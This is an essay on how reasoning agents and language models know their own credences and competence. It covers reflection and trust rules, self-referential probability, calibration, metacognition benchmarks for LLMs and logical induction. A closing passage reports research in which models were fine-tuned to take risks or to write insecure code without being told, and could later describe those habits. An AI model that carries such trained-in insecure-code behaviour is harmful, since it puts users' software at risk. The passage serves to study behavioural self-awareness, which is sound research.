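Dorst, Levinstein and colleagues (2021) show in *Deference Done Better* that New Reflection is too weak. To adapt their example, suppose that a reporter can't see how a coin landed or what the answerer's credences are. The reporter gives heads 50% and knows that the answerer gives heads 20% if the coin landed heads and 80% if it landed tails. The reporter satisfies New Reflection because learning the answerer's credence would reveal how the coin landed. But the answerer always favours the wrong side, so anyone who let the answerer choose an even-money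 bet for them would certainly lose.

They consider several rules between these two. The simplest, *Simple Trust*, replaces an exact credence with a minimum:

$$P(q \mid P(q)\ge t)\ge t$$

If you learn that the expert is *at least* 70% confident of rain, you should be at least 70% confident too. Suppose the answerer gives heads 90% when the coin landed heads, and gives tails 80% when it landed tails. The reporter should trust the answerer but not copy its probabilities exactly, because a reporter that learns the answerer gives heads 90% can infer that the coin landed heads, and should be certain of it.

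A stronger rule, *Trust*, applies the same idea to conditional probabilities, but even this doesn't guarantee that you would want the expert to make your decisions. In one of their examples, you give three possibilities probabilities of 17%, 56% and 27%. A gamble wins 29 in the first case, loses 3 in the second and loses 13 in the third, so you expect to lose 0.26. The expert would accept the gamble whichever of three possible sets of credences it has, because each predicts a gain of at least 0.3. You can satisfy Trust towards this expert and still not want it to choose for you. *Total Trust* rules this out by extending the condition to estimates of any quantity *X*:

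$$E(X \mid E(X)\ge t)\ge t$$

Dorst and colleagues prove that you satisfy Total Trust towards an expert exactly when, for every possible decision, you expect the expert's choice to turn out at least as well as your own. The table compares the rules on the three examples.

| Rule | Clock | Answerer that favours the right side | Answerer that favours the wrong side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection | Fails | Fails | Fails |
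| New Reflection | Holds | Holds | Holds |
| Simple Trust | Fails | Holds | Fails |
| Total Trust | Fails | Holds | Fails |

The clock fails Simple Trust because learning that its credence in *H* is at most 2/3 would make the agent certain of *H*. Trust also limits how far an agent's credence can depart from its beliefs about what that credence should be. For example, if it is at least 90% confident that it should be at least 90% confident of something, it must be at least 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% confident of it. The clock agent has credence 2/3 that its credence in *H* being false should be 1/3. By the same rule, its credence that *H* is false should be at least 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9, so its credence in *H* should be at most 7/9. Dorst would conclude that the simple clock is a wrong description of rational credences, while someone who sides with Williamson could conclude that agents with limited eyesight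 sometimes shouldn't trust their own credences.

### A sentence about its own probability

An agent with perfect eyesight would avoid the problem of the clock, but some claims about its own credences would still cause trouble. In the 1930s, the logician Alfred Tarski proved that a sufficiently expressive formal language can't contain its own definition of truth. If it did, it would include a sentence that is true exactly when it is not true. In 2013, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety organisation, announced a partial way round this result in *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper*. The approach, developed by Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász, relies on the fact that a language can contain a symbol for the probabilities that a reasoner assigns to the language's sentences.

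Those probabilities can't be known exactly, however. Suppose that whenever the system assigns a sentence some probability, it is certain that it assigns exactly that probability. Now consider a sentence *G* that is true exactly when its own probability is below 1:

$$G \leftrightarrow P(\ulcorner G\urcorner)<1$$

The corner marks show that *P* applies to the sentence *G* as a piece of text. If the system gives *G* a probability below 1, it is certain that it does so. But *G* is the claim that its own probability is below 1, so the system must also be certain of *G*, which is a contradiction. If the system gives *G* probability 1, it is certain of that too, so it must be certain that *G* is false and give it probability 0, which is also a contradiction.

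Christiano and colleagues avoid the contradiction by requiring only approximate self-knowledge. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*,

$$a<P(\varphi)<b \;\Rightarrow\; P\big(a<P(\ulcorner\varphi\urcorner)<b\big)=1$$

If the system assigns a sentence a probability of 80%, it can be certain that this probability is strictly between 79.9% and 80.1%, or strictly within any narrower range around 80%. It need not be certain that the probability is exactly 80%.

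This helps with a sentence that says its own probability is below one half. Any probability above or below one half would be self-defeating, like the predictions of the agent that asked for help whenever it gave itself less than an even chance of success, so the probability must be exactly one half. The system can then know that the probability is extremely close to one half without knowing which side it is on, and it gives each side half its credence.

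For *G*, the only consistent probability is 1. The system is certain that the probability of *G* is above 0.9, above 0.99 and above any other rational number below 1. It is also certain of *G*, and therefore certain that the probability is below 1. This last belief is wrong, but by less than any positive rational number. It is mathematically possible because the system can treat the value of *P* for *G* as falling short of 1 by an infinitely small amount.

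Christiano and colleagues prove that such probabilities exist by using a fixed-point theorem, which is related to but more powerful than the argument that a continuous self-prediction can always be accurate. The proof doesn't provide a way to compute the probabilities, which is one reason researchers later turned to logical induction. A real machine can still store a probability for *G* and read the stored number exactly, but it can't combine exact readings with fully coherent probabilities for sentences like *G*. Its probability that Canberra is the capital of Australia raises no such difficulty, because whether that is true doesn't depend on what the machine believes.

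## Confidence as knowledge of one's own competence

An agent's credences can be consistent with one another and still all be too high. To see whether its confidence amounts to knowledge of its own competence, we have to compare that confidence with a record of its right and wrong answers. We can check both calibration and *metacognitive sensitivity*, which is how well the agent's confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones.

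### Two agents with the same score

Suppose two agents each answer 100 questions and get 70 right. The *uniform agent* reports 70% confidence in every answer. The *sorting agent* reports 90% confidence in 60 answers, of which 54 are right, and 40% in the other 40, of which 16 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the sorting agent helps a user decide which answers to check.

The usual measure of sensitivity is the *area under the curve*. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The sorting agent has 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones, which make 2,100 pairs:

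- In 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs, the right answer has the higher confidence.
- In 16 × 6 = 96 pairs, the wrong answer does.
- In the remaining 54 × 6 + 16 × 24 = 708 pairs, the two are equal.

$$\text{Area}=\frac{1296+\tfrac12\cdot 708}{2100}=\frac{1650}{2100}\approx 0.79$$

For the uniform agent every pair is a tie, so the area is 0.50, the same as for confidence assigned at random.

An agent can also be sensitive without being calibrated. Suppose an *overconfident agent* reports 99% confidence wherever the sorting agent reports 90%, and 95% wherever the sorting agent reports 40%. Its area is still 0.79, because the area depends only on the order of the confidence values. But its average confidence is 97%, and only 70% of its answers are correct.

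To see how this affects an agent's score, suppose that a right answer earns a point, a wrong answer loses one and declining to answer scores zero. An agent should answer whenever it is more than 50% confident. The table also gives the *Brier score*, the average squared gap between an agent's confidence and the truth (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better, and an agent that always says "50%" scores 0.25.

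| Agent | Calibrated? | Area | Brier score | Questions answered | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Yes | 0.50 | 0.21 | 100 | 40 |
| Sorting | Yes | 0.79 | 0.15 | 60 | 48 |
| Overconfident | No | 0.79 | 0.28 | 100 | 40 |

The overconfident agent gains nothing from its sensitivity, because its confidence never falls below 50% and so it never declines.

### Correcting for difficulty

The area also depends on how hard the task is. An agent might judge which way some dots are drifting from a single noisy reading, as in the simplest version of Fleming and Daw's model, and work out its confidence correctly from that reading. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the agent is right 84% of the time and its area is about 0.80. If the standard deviation doubles, the agent is right 69% of the time and its area falls to about 0.66. The agent uses its evidence perfectly in both cases,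 but weaker evidence makes right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

Psychologists often want to compare people who differ in how well they do the task itself, so many use meta-d′, which Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau introduced in 2012. The ordinary d′ is the distance between the average readings for "left" and "right", divided by the standard deviation of the noise. In the example, it is 2 for the easier task and 1 for the harder one. Meta-d′ is the d′ that would produce a person's actual confidence ratings if they used their evidence perfectly. Someone who is right 84% of the time but has an area of only 0.66 has a d′ of 2 and a meta-d′ of about 1, so their confidence ratings show about half the sensitivity that their choices do. Peters and Azimi Asrari describe meta-d′ as assuming that self-assessment adds noise.

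The correction works best when all the questions are about equally hard, as in many laboratory tasks. Quiz questions for language models range from trivial to nearly impossible, so an agent can get a large area just by recognising which questions are easy and which are hard.

### Which signal is the model's own uncertainty?

All these measures need a confidence value for each answer. For a language model, this value could be the token probability, the model's stated confidence, or how often the model gives the same answer over repeated attempts.

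Token probability and consistency are closely related because, at a temperature of 1, a model picks tokens in proportion to their probabilities. A one-token answer with a probability of 0.8 will appear in about 80% of attempts. Longer answers are harder to measure because different wordings of the same answer, such as "Washington" and "George Washington", split its probability. Reasoning adds another complication. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025) found that models that reason before answering tended to give nearly all the probability to one option, having already settled on it. The same model might still reach a different option on another attempt.

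Signals of a model's confidence can conflict. Ackerman asked xAI's Grok 3 when a patch to the video game *Terraria* had added sawmills. It answered May 16, 2011, with an average token probability of 0.74. Later, in a game, it could either answer the same question or pass it to a teammate who had answered only 5 of 50 earlier questions correctly. It passed the question on, although its output expressed little confidence in the teammate and gave May 16, 2011 as the answer it would have chosen. The token probability and the repeated answer both suggest that Grok 3 was fairly confident, but its choice to pass makes sense only if it estimated its own chance of being right at less than about 10%.

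Rosa (2026), in *Can machines be uncertain?*, argues that a state is a system's own uncertainty only if it plays the role of uncertainty in the system as a whole, for instance by making it hesitate. Rosa imagines a program that treats any claim as true if a network inside it is more than 80% confident of that claim. When the network is 85% confident, the program draws further conclusions from the claim as if it were certain. Rosa prefers to say that this program isn't uncertain at all, rather than that it is uncertain and ignores its own uncertainty. The second description would require a rule for when a system inherits the uncertainty of its parts, since a program that contains one certain network and one uncertain one, and always follows the certain one, doesn't seem uncertain.

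IBM's Watson, which beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, would pass Rosa's test. According to Scientific American's *Can Animals or Computers Have Metacognition?*, Watson calculated a confidence rating for its answers and used the rating to decide whether to press the buzzer.

Rosa's choice affects what counts as self-knowledge. If the program in the example reports "I am certain", the report is true on Rosa's view, but false if the network's 85% is the program's own uncertainty. Rosa accepts the drawback that we can no longer criticise the program for ignoring its own doubts. The view is also hard to apply to language models, because a signal can affect only some of a model's behaviour. A token probability of 0.85 may not show in the flat statement "The capital is Canberra" but still make the model more likely to ask for help. Measuring which signal influences which behaviour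 seems more useful than picking one as the real uncertainty.

### Early results

Token probabilities were the first of these signals to get close attention. Jiang, Araki and colleagues (2020), in *How Can We Know When Language Models Know?*, tested whether T5, BART and GPT-2 had calibrated probabilities when answering questions, and reported "a relatively emphatic no". Two years later, Kadavath and colleagues got much better results from models with up to 52 billion parameters. Their questions were multiple-choice and the models only had to name a letter, which avoided the problem of one answer having several possible wordings. Calibration improved with model size.

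Replacing one of the options with "none of the above" made the model's calibration worse. So did the further training that turns a model into an assistant, though raising the temperature to 2.5 largely corrected the effect of that training. With two options, this temperature turns a probability of 99% into 86% and leaves the order of the model's confidence values unchanged, so it can improve calibration but not sensitivity.

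Kadavath and colleagues trained their largest model to predict its own success on trivia, then tested it on arithmetic. Its predictions had an area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.93 but a Brier score of 0.19. Training on several kinds of task, including arithmetic, raised the AUROC only to 0.99 but cut the Brier score to 0.04. The model trained on trivia could therefore already tell which arithmetic problems it would get right, and mainly needed to learn what probabilities to assign. On a story-completion task, its AUROC was only 0.61, so there it also needed to learn to tell which problems it would get right.

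### How often leading models guess

More recent figures come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark of factual questions on which models may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all responses that are not right:

$$\text{rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{declined}}$$

Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put the rate in November 2026 at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum reasoning effort. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 at 50%, also at maximum effort. Google's models guessed far less, at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its successor, Gemini 4 Carbon, according to the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026).

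OpenAI's models had even higher guessing rates. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, without loss of accuracy. The rate later rose to 59%, but the benchmark's questions had changed, so the rise doesn't show that the newer model guesses more. Artificial Analysis (2025) blames much of the guessing on tests that reward right answers without penalizing wrong ones, since a guess can only help on such tests.

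These rates measure a model's willingness to guess at least as much as its knowledge of its own competence. If the uniform agent answers all 100 questions, its rate is 30/30, or 100%. If it declines them all, its rate is 0%, although it knows no more about itself than before. If the sorting agent declines its 40 doubtful questions, its rate is 6/46, or 13%, and the 46 include 16 declined questions that it would have answered correctly. In the actual results, the tiny model LFM3-1.7B has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 4% at medium effort.

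A high rate can also make a model look less reliable than it is. Claude Fable 5.2 gets the most questions right, 79%, and has a net score (right minus wrong) of 67, so it must get about 12% wrong. That is roughly 57% of the 21% it doesn't get right, a rate close to GPT-6.2 Astra's. But a user who asks it one of these difficult questions has only about a one in eight chance of getting a wrong answer.

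To measure sensitivity, testers would also need to know how a model would have done on the questions it declined.

### Games without self-reports

Ackerman (ICLR 2026) first had seventeen models answer 447 hard science questions and 500 obscure factual ones, in both multiple-choice and short-answer form. The models then played games in which knowing their own competence would help them, but they did not have to describe it.

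The idea comes from research on animals. The psychologist David Smith trained a dolphin named Natua to choose one lever for high tones and another for low ones, and rewarded each correct choice with a fish. A third lever let Natua skip to an easier trial. The dolphin learned to use it only when the tone was hard to classify.

In Ackerman's *Delegate Game*, the model and an imaginary teammate try to get as many questions right as possible between them:

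1. The model sees 50 earlier questions and which of them the teammate got right.
2. For each new question, it either answers or passes the question to the teammate.
3. Ackerman compares these choices with how the model did on the same questions in the original test.

A model could do well by spotting questions that are hard for everyone. Ackerman therefore adjusted for topic, question length, human ratings of difficulty and, where possible, the model's own estimate of how many college-educated people would know the answer. After this adjustment, the correlation between having been right originally and choosing to answer never exceeded 0.3. Choices correlated more strongly with the model's original uncertainty, measured by how widely it had spread its probability over the options, reaching nearly 0.5 for the best model. Comparing choices with uncertainty is probably the fairer test of self-knowledge,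 because the token probabilities were a poor guide to which answers were right, with areas under the ROC curve between 0.50 and 0.75.

The models made little use of what they knew. Only Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the team's score above what its better member would have scored alone, by 5.4 percentage points on science questions and 8.6 on factual ones. Some models hardly ever passed a question on, even to a teammate with a perfect record. Newer models generally showed more self-knowledge, and the newest in the study date from August 2025, so current models may well do better.

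The *Second Chance Game* tests whether a model can anticipate its own answer. Ackerman told models that their earlier answer to a question was wrong, without showing it to them, and asked for a different one. To comply reliably, a model has to work out what it would have said. As a control, Ackerman told the models instead that their answer had been lost. The best models changed their answers only about half as much as perfect self-prediction would require. Even those changes might not have come from self-prediction, because the models might have been choosing at random, picking implausible options or answering more erratically. Ackerman could rule out all three explanations on both sets of multiple-choice questions only for GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o Mini. When these models changed their answer, they tended to switch to the option they had originally ranked second.

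### Confidence from surface cues

The sorting agent might know much less about itself than its results suggest. If its 60 confident answers are all about geography and its 40 doubtful ones are all about chemistry, it could produce every number from a table listing 90% for geography and 40% for chemistry, without any information about individual answers. Similarly, the dolphin may have learned that mid-pitched tones rarely earn a fish, without registering any uncertainty of its own.

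People rely on cues too. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued in 1997 that people judge how well they will remember something from cues such as how hard the material looks, how often they have studied it and how easily it comes to mind, rather than by reading the strength of the memory directly. Unlike the others, the last cue depends on what happens inside the person. An onlooker can see that a question is about chemistry, but not how readily the answer came. The objection is therefore strongest against confidence based on *public* cues, which anyone who reads the question could use.

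Language models clearly use public cues, and often badly. In the Delegate Game, these cues often predicted a model's choices at least as well as its own uncertainty did. Nearly 30% of the cues that had a significant effect shifted choices in the wrong direction. For example, several models passed on more of the questions that asked for a number, although they were better than average at those. When Ackerman asked models directly how confident they were, their answers followed public cues more closely than their choices in the game did, and mostly followed their token probabilities less closely. This is a reason to trust models' choices over their stated confidence.

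Adjusting for known cues can't rule out cues that nobody thought of. A better method is to compare models that know different things. Kadavath and colleagues compared two models, A and B, that had the same design but had learned from different texts, on questions that only one of them could answer. On average, A gave itself a 46% chance of answering correctly on the questions only A could answer and 41% on those only B could. B gave itself 48% on its own questions and 41% on A's. General difficulty can't explain this pattern, because it would make both models more confident on the same group of questions. But the gaps are only 5 to 7 points, so the models' predictions probably depended mostly on things that made questions hard for both.

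An experimenter could get a cleaner result by controlling what a model learns:

1. Invent 200 people and toss a coin for each. If it lands heads, train the model on that person's birthplace. If it lands tails, train it on their profession.
2. Ask the model where each of the 200 was born and how confident it is.
3. Repeat this with a second copy of the original model, swapping heads and tails.

All the names would be equally familiar, and the questions would differ only in the name. Since a coin flip decided which birthplaces the model learned, nobody could tell from the questions which ones it knew. If its confidence still had an area under the ROC curve well above 0.50, and the pattern reversed in the second copy, the confidence would have to depend on the model's own state. This wouldn't show whether the model had stored a record of what it knew or had tried to answer and registered how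 easily the answer came, though either would go beyond a public cue.

Even then, a low-confidence answer might just compete less strongly with the option of passing, so the model could pass without representing its confidence at all. Ackerman tested for this with a version of the game in which models first said only whether they would answer. The effect was smaller but generally remained.

Many users ask the sorting agent a mixture of questions, and they get equally useful warnings whether it reads its own state or consults a table of topics. But a chemist who asks only about chemistry will see "40%" beside every answer if the agent uses the table. These estimates are calibrated, but they don't help the chemist decide which answers to check.

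The difference also matters when the agent's situation changes. Kadavath and colleagues' largest model estimated an 18% chance that it knew which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013. When an encyclopedia article containing the answer preceded the question, the estimate rose to 78%. A table of topics would have given the same number both times. Irrelevant hints for maths problems lowered the model's confidence, so it wasn't merely reacting to extra text. Wrong but relevant hints raised its confidence, though less than correct ones did.

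## Self-knowledge in an agent that keeps learning

Learning can make an agent's self-knowledge out of date. An agent may correctly believe that it gets 40% of chemistry questions right, but after it studies chemistry, that belief may be false. To keep its self-model accurate, the agent has to update it as it learns, and it needs some way to notice when the self-model is out of date.

### An estimate that stays ten points behind

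Suppose an agent answers questions in batches, and practice raises its success rate by one percentage point per batch. It also keeps an estimate of that rate. After each batch, it moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards the score it has just got. If the estimate starts out right, it is 1 point too low in the next batch, 1.9 points too low in the one after, and 2.7 in the one after that. If *g* is the gap in one batch, the gap in the next is

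$$g' = 0.9\,g + 1$$

The gap stops growing when *g* = 0.9*g* + 1, which gives *g* = 10. From then on, as long as the agent keeps improving at the same rate, it reports a rate 10 points below its real one, such as 60% when the real rate is 70%. In general, the steady gap equals the improvement per batch divided by the fraction of the gap that the agent closes with each batch.

Closing more of the gap each time shortens the lag but makes the estimate noisier, because a single batch is a small sample. If an agent gets about half its questions right, its score will vary through luck alone by about 5 points on 100 questions and about 16 points on 10. The table shows the typical error of the estimate from lag and noise combined, in percentage points.

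| Fraction of the gap closed per batch | Lag | Typical error, 100 questions per batch | Typical error, 10 questions per batch |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10 | 10.1 | 10.6 |
| One quarter | 4 | 4.4 | 7.2 |
| One half | 2 | 3.5 | 9.3 |
| All of it | 1 | 5.1 | 15.8 |

With large batches it is best to close about half the gap, and with small ones about a quarter. If the agent had stopped learning, there would be no lag, and closing a tenth would be best of all, with a typical error of only 1.1 points on large batches. To choose how quickly to revise its self-estimate, the agent therefore has to know how quickly it is changing, which is one more fact about itself that can go out of date. (Fast revision has another risk when predictions affect performance, since an agent that simply adopts its latest success rate can swing back and forth forever.)

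The agent could also notice that its scores keep exceeding its estimate by ten points, and add ten to the estimate. This works as long as the agent keeps improving at the same pace. If it stops improving, the uncorrected estimate catches up with its scores, and the correction leaves the agent up to ten points overconfident until it revises the correction.

### Certain of being calibrated

A *coherent Bayesian* is an idealized agent whose credences obey the laws of probability and which updates them by conditioning on whatever it observes. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Dawid proved that if such an agent learns each outcome before making its next forecast, it is certain that it will be well calibrated.

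Let *p*ᵢ be the agent's forecast for day *i*, and let *y*ᵢ be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The idea behind the proof is short:

1. The forecast *p*ᵢ is the agent's own probability for the event, given everything it knows that day. By its own lights, the surprise *y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ is therefore zero on average.
2. Since this is true every day whatever has happened before, the agent expects no systematic run of surprises in one direction. It gives probability 1 to their cancelling out in the long run:

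$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(y_i-p_i)\;\rightarrow\;0$$

3. The same reasoning applies to any endless series of days that the agent can pick out before seeing their outcomes, such as all the days on which it said 30%.

Whether an agent expects to be well calibrated can depend on whether it sees the results of its forecasts. Suppose a coin has either two heads or two tails, and you think each equally likely. If nobody shows you the results, you should forecast 50% for heads on every toss, but you know you will be badly calibrated because the frequency of heads will be either 0% or 100%. If you see the first toss, you can forecast every later one correctly. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, give a general result for events whose order makes no difference to the agent's probabilities. Without feedback, the agent expects to be calibrated on such events only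 if it regards them as independent.

Dawid himself called the theorem's implications for the theory of coherence "destructive". Every coherent Bayesian that gets feedback is certain of its own calibration, even one with absurd beliefs about the weather. It would be just as certain if its forecasts were hopeless, so its confidence is ungrounded. Even if a hundred events that it put at 40% all happen, it will revise its forecasts but still give probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run.

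Someone outside the agent can draw a different conclusion. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), Dawid treats calibration as a minimal "sanity check". The agent is sure that its average forecast will match the overall frequency in the long run, so a mismatch discredits its whole set of probabilities. Passing the check proves much less, since the uniform agent would pass it too.

### A sequence that defeats every forecast

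Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, showed that no method of this kind is calibrated for every possible sequence of outcomes. The simplest version of the counterexample is an event that happens exactly when the agent's forecast for it is below one half. Every event with a forecast of 40% then happens, and no event with a forecast of 60% does. Changing the forecasting method doesn't help, because the outcomes depend on whatever the new method forecasts. (If the agent says 40% and 60% equally often, half the events happen and its average forecast is 50%, so it still passes the weakest version of Dawid's check.)

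The two results don't contradict each other. Consider how probable the agent itself finds this sequence. When it forecasts less than one half, the event happens, and when it forecasts one half or more, the event doesn't. Either way, the actual outcome is one to which the agent gave a probability of at most one half. The probability it gives to the first *n* outcomes is therefore

$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n)\;\le\;\left(\tfrac12\right)^{n}$$

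which is less than one in a million after 20 days and falls to zero in the limit. The agent is certain of being calibrated only because it is certain that the world is not like this.

*Can Machines Learn the True Probabilities?* (2024) argues that Dawid's result fails for an agent that gives Oakes's case a positive probability. The bound above shows that a coherent agent can't give the case a positive probability, at least in this version. That seems more worrying to me, since coherence then requires the agent to rule out one of the ways it could be wrong. *Failure of Calibration is Typical* (2013) goes further and argues that every forecasting system fails a basic test of calibration on *typical* sequences. "Typical" is meant in the topological sense, and typical sequences needn't be probable, so a forecaster that trusts its own probabilities can still dismiss this result.

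### Forecasting with dice

Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra replied to Oakes in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998). They showed that an agent can be calibrated against any sequence of outcomes if it chooses its forecasts partly at random. An opponent who knows the agent's method and whole record may choose the outcomes, but must fix each one before the agent makes its random choice.

One simple method allows only the forecasts 0%, 10%, 20% and so on. For each of these, the agent keeps a running error, the number of events that have happened minus the number its forecasts implied. Suppose events it put at 40% have happened 6 times too often, and events it put at 50% have happened 3 times too rarely. It now says 40% with probability one third and 50% with probability two thirds. To see whether the errors tend to grow, multiply each one by the change the next outcome would make to it, and average over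 the dice:

$$\text{event happens:}\quad \tfrac13\cdot 6\cdot 0.6+\tfrac23\cdot(-3)\cdot 0.5=0.2$$

$$\text{event doesn't:}\quad \tfrac13\cdot 6\cdot(-0.4)+\tfrac23\cdot(-3)\cdot(-0.5)=0.2$$

The two results are equal, so the opponent gains nothing by choosing one outcome over the other. The remaining 0.2 comes from the ten-point step between the forecasts, and smaller steps would reduce it. A forecast of 0% can't be too high and a forecast of 100% can't be too low, so the agent can always find either a forecast that already has no error or a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts.

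*A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) shows that a version of Oakes's example also defeats randomised forecasts with any fixed level of precision, so the agent has to keep making its forecasts more precise.

The method uses only the agent's past forecasts and their results, so a record alone is enough to correct an agent's confidence. This also means that an agent can be well calibrated while understanding nothing about the events it forecasts. Randomizing the forecasts does not help when the outcome reacts to the forecast the agent announces, as it can when the agent predicts its own behaviour.

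### Probabilities as market prices

Dawid's agent also has, in effect, unlimited computing power. The laws of probability require it to be at least as sure of any mathematical truth as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, even if nobody has worked that truth out yet. A real agent is uncertain about such truths, including some about itself. For example, its own program's output tomorrow may follow from facts it already has, but it can't know that output until it has done the computation.

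Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, propose a standard for reasoners in this position. They treat a probability as a price. If the reasoner gives a sentence a probability of 80%, anyone may buy or sell, for 80 cents, a share that pays a dollar if the sentence is true. The setting has three parts:

- The reasoner publishes a list of prices each day, written *P*ₙ for day *n*.
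- A slow theorem-prover works in the background and settles more and more sentences.
- Traders buy and sell at the day's prices, following strategies that a computer can work out reasonably quickly.

A trader *exploits* the reasoner if its possible winnings grow without limit while its possible losses stay bounded. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner that no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one.

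Many other properties follow from this requirement. For example, the price of a sentence must eventually settle, because otherwise a trader could keep buying low and selling high. The reasoner also learns patterns before the theorem-prover has checked them. In *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

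A stale self-estimate is also a pattern that a trader can exploit. Suppose the prices of "my answer to question *n* is right" were always ten cents too low. A trader who bought one share each day would make ten cents a day on average. A logical inductor would eventually have to correct this error, provided that the theorem-prover settled the questions.

#### Knowing its current prices

The *introspection theorem* concerns what the reasoner believes about its own probabilities. Take any efficiently computable series of sentences φₙ, with lower bounds *a*ₙ and upper bounds *b*ₙ, and any efficiently computable series of margins δₙ that shrinks to zero. Then there are errors εₙ, also shrinking to zero, such that

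$$a_n+\delta_n<P_n(\varphi_n)<b_n-\delta_n\;\Rightarrow\;P_n\big(a_n<P_n(\ulcorner\varphi_n\urcorner)<b_n\big)>1-\varepsilon_n$$

If the price is clearly outside the bounds, the reasoner assigns a probability of less than εₙ to the price being inside them. For example, a reasoner that assigns φₙ a probability of 80% becomes almost certain that this probability is between 79% and 81%. If it didn't, a trader could read the price of φₙ, buy shares in the true statement about that price, and make a profit. The theorem has the same form as the 2013 reflection principle, but a computer can calculate its probabilities.

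#### Claims that defeat themselves

Logical inductors also meet Oakes's sequence in another form. Let χₙ be a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on day *n* is below some threshold *p*:

$$\chi_n\leftrightarrow P_n(\ulcorner\chi_n\urcorner)<p \qquad\text{and then}\qquad \lim_{n\to\infty}P_n(\chi_n)=p$$

If a sentence claims that its own price is below 50 cents, a price of 40 cents makes it true, so a trader can buy it for 40 cents and receive a dollar. At 60 cents the sentence is false, and a trader can profit by selling it. Only prices very close to 50 cents leave little to exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a friend with a precise brain scanner, who asks how likely you think it is that you will assign this claim a probability below 80% at ten tomorrow morning. Your credence should end up so close to 80% that you can't tell whether the scanner will show it above or below.

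An observer who could read the price to many decimal places would still find that the sentence was true whenever the price was slightly too low. The reasoner escapes Oakes's argument because efficient traders' orders have to vary smoothly with the price, so the traders can't respond to differences that fine.

#### Trusting its later self

A learning agent also has beliefs about what it will believe later. A logical inductor's current price roughly equals the price it expects on a later day *f*(*n*), so it doesn't expect its future learning to push it in a particular direction. That alone is weak. An agent could be certain that it will later believe φ if φ is false and reject it if φ is true, and still expect an average price of 50%. The *self-trust theorem* rules this out:

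$$E_n\big[\mathbf{1}(\varphi_n)\cdot I_n\big]\;\gtrsim\;p_n\cdot E_n\big[I_n\big]$$

Here *E*ₙ is the reasoner's expectation on day *n*, and **1**(φₙ) is 1 if φₙ is true and 0 if not. The quantity *I*ₙ is 1 if the later price of φₙ is clearly above *p*ₙ, 0 if it isn't above *p*ₙ, and between 0 and 1 if it is only just above. The sign ≳ allows a shortfall that shrinks to zero. Roughly, the formula means that if the reasoner learned that it would later give φ a probability above 80%, it would give φ at least about 80% now.

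The blurred boundary in *I*ₙ is necessary. If a sentence is true exactly when its later price is below 80%, and the reasoner learned that the later price would be above 80%, it should conclude that the sentence is false and give it almost no credence. An agent with exact information about its later credences can sometimes do better than its later self, so it shouldn't always defer.

#### Guarantees only in the limit

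These theorems show that the errors eventually shrink to zero, but they give no useful bound on how long this takes, so an engineer can't use them to predict how far behind a particular agent's self-model will be at a given time. A logical inductor also remains one if somebody changes its prices arbitrarily on a finite number of days, so it could be wrong about itself for the first million days and still satisfy every theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical", and they add that the algorithm wastes resources and doesn't decide what to think about. Still, logical induction proves that a reasoner can keep learning, know its own credences to any fixed precision in the long run, and trust its own development without contradiction.

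### Habits that models learn to describe

Trained language models have no such guarantees, yet they sometimes learn a surprising amount about their own training. In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on examples of a habit without ever describing it. In one setting, a model repeatedly chose between options such as a 50% chance of a large reward and a smaller certain one, and training always favoured the gamble. When the researchers asked how it would describe its predisposition when deciding between two lotteries, it answered "Risk-seeking". A model they had trained to write insecure code could report that its code was insecure.

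Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these settings with smaller open models. The third was a game called Make Me Say, in which the model tries to get another player to say a secret word without using the word itself. They froze each model's original weights and trained only an *adapter*, a small set of extra numbers. The table gives the share of answers about the model's behaviour that matched the trained habit. The middle column is for the smallest possible adapter, on a single layer, and the last is for a model with a fixed vector added to its activations instead of an adapter.

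| Habit | Adapter on all layers | Smallest adapter | Vector only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Writing insecure code | 82% | 85% | 87% |
| Getting someone to say "ring" | 72% | 66% | 66% |
| Getting someone to say "spring" | 68% | 56% | 61% |

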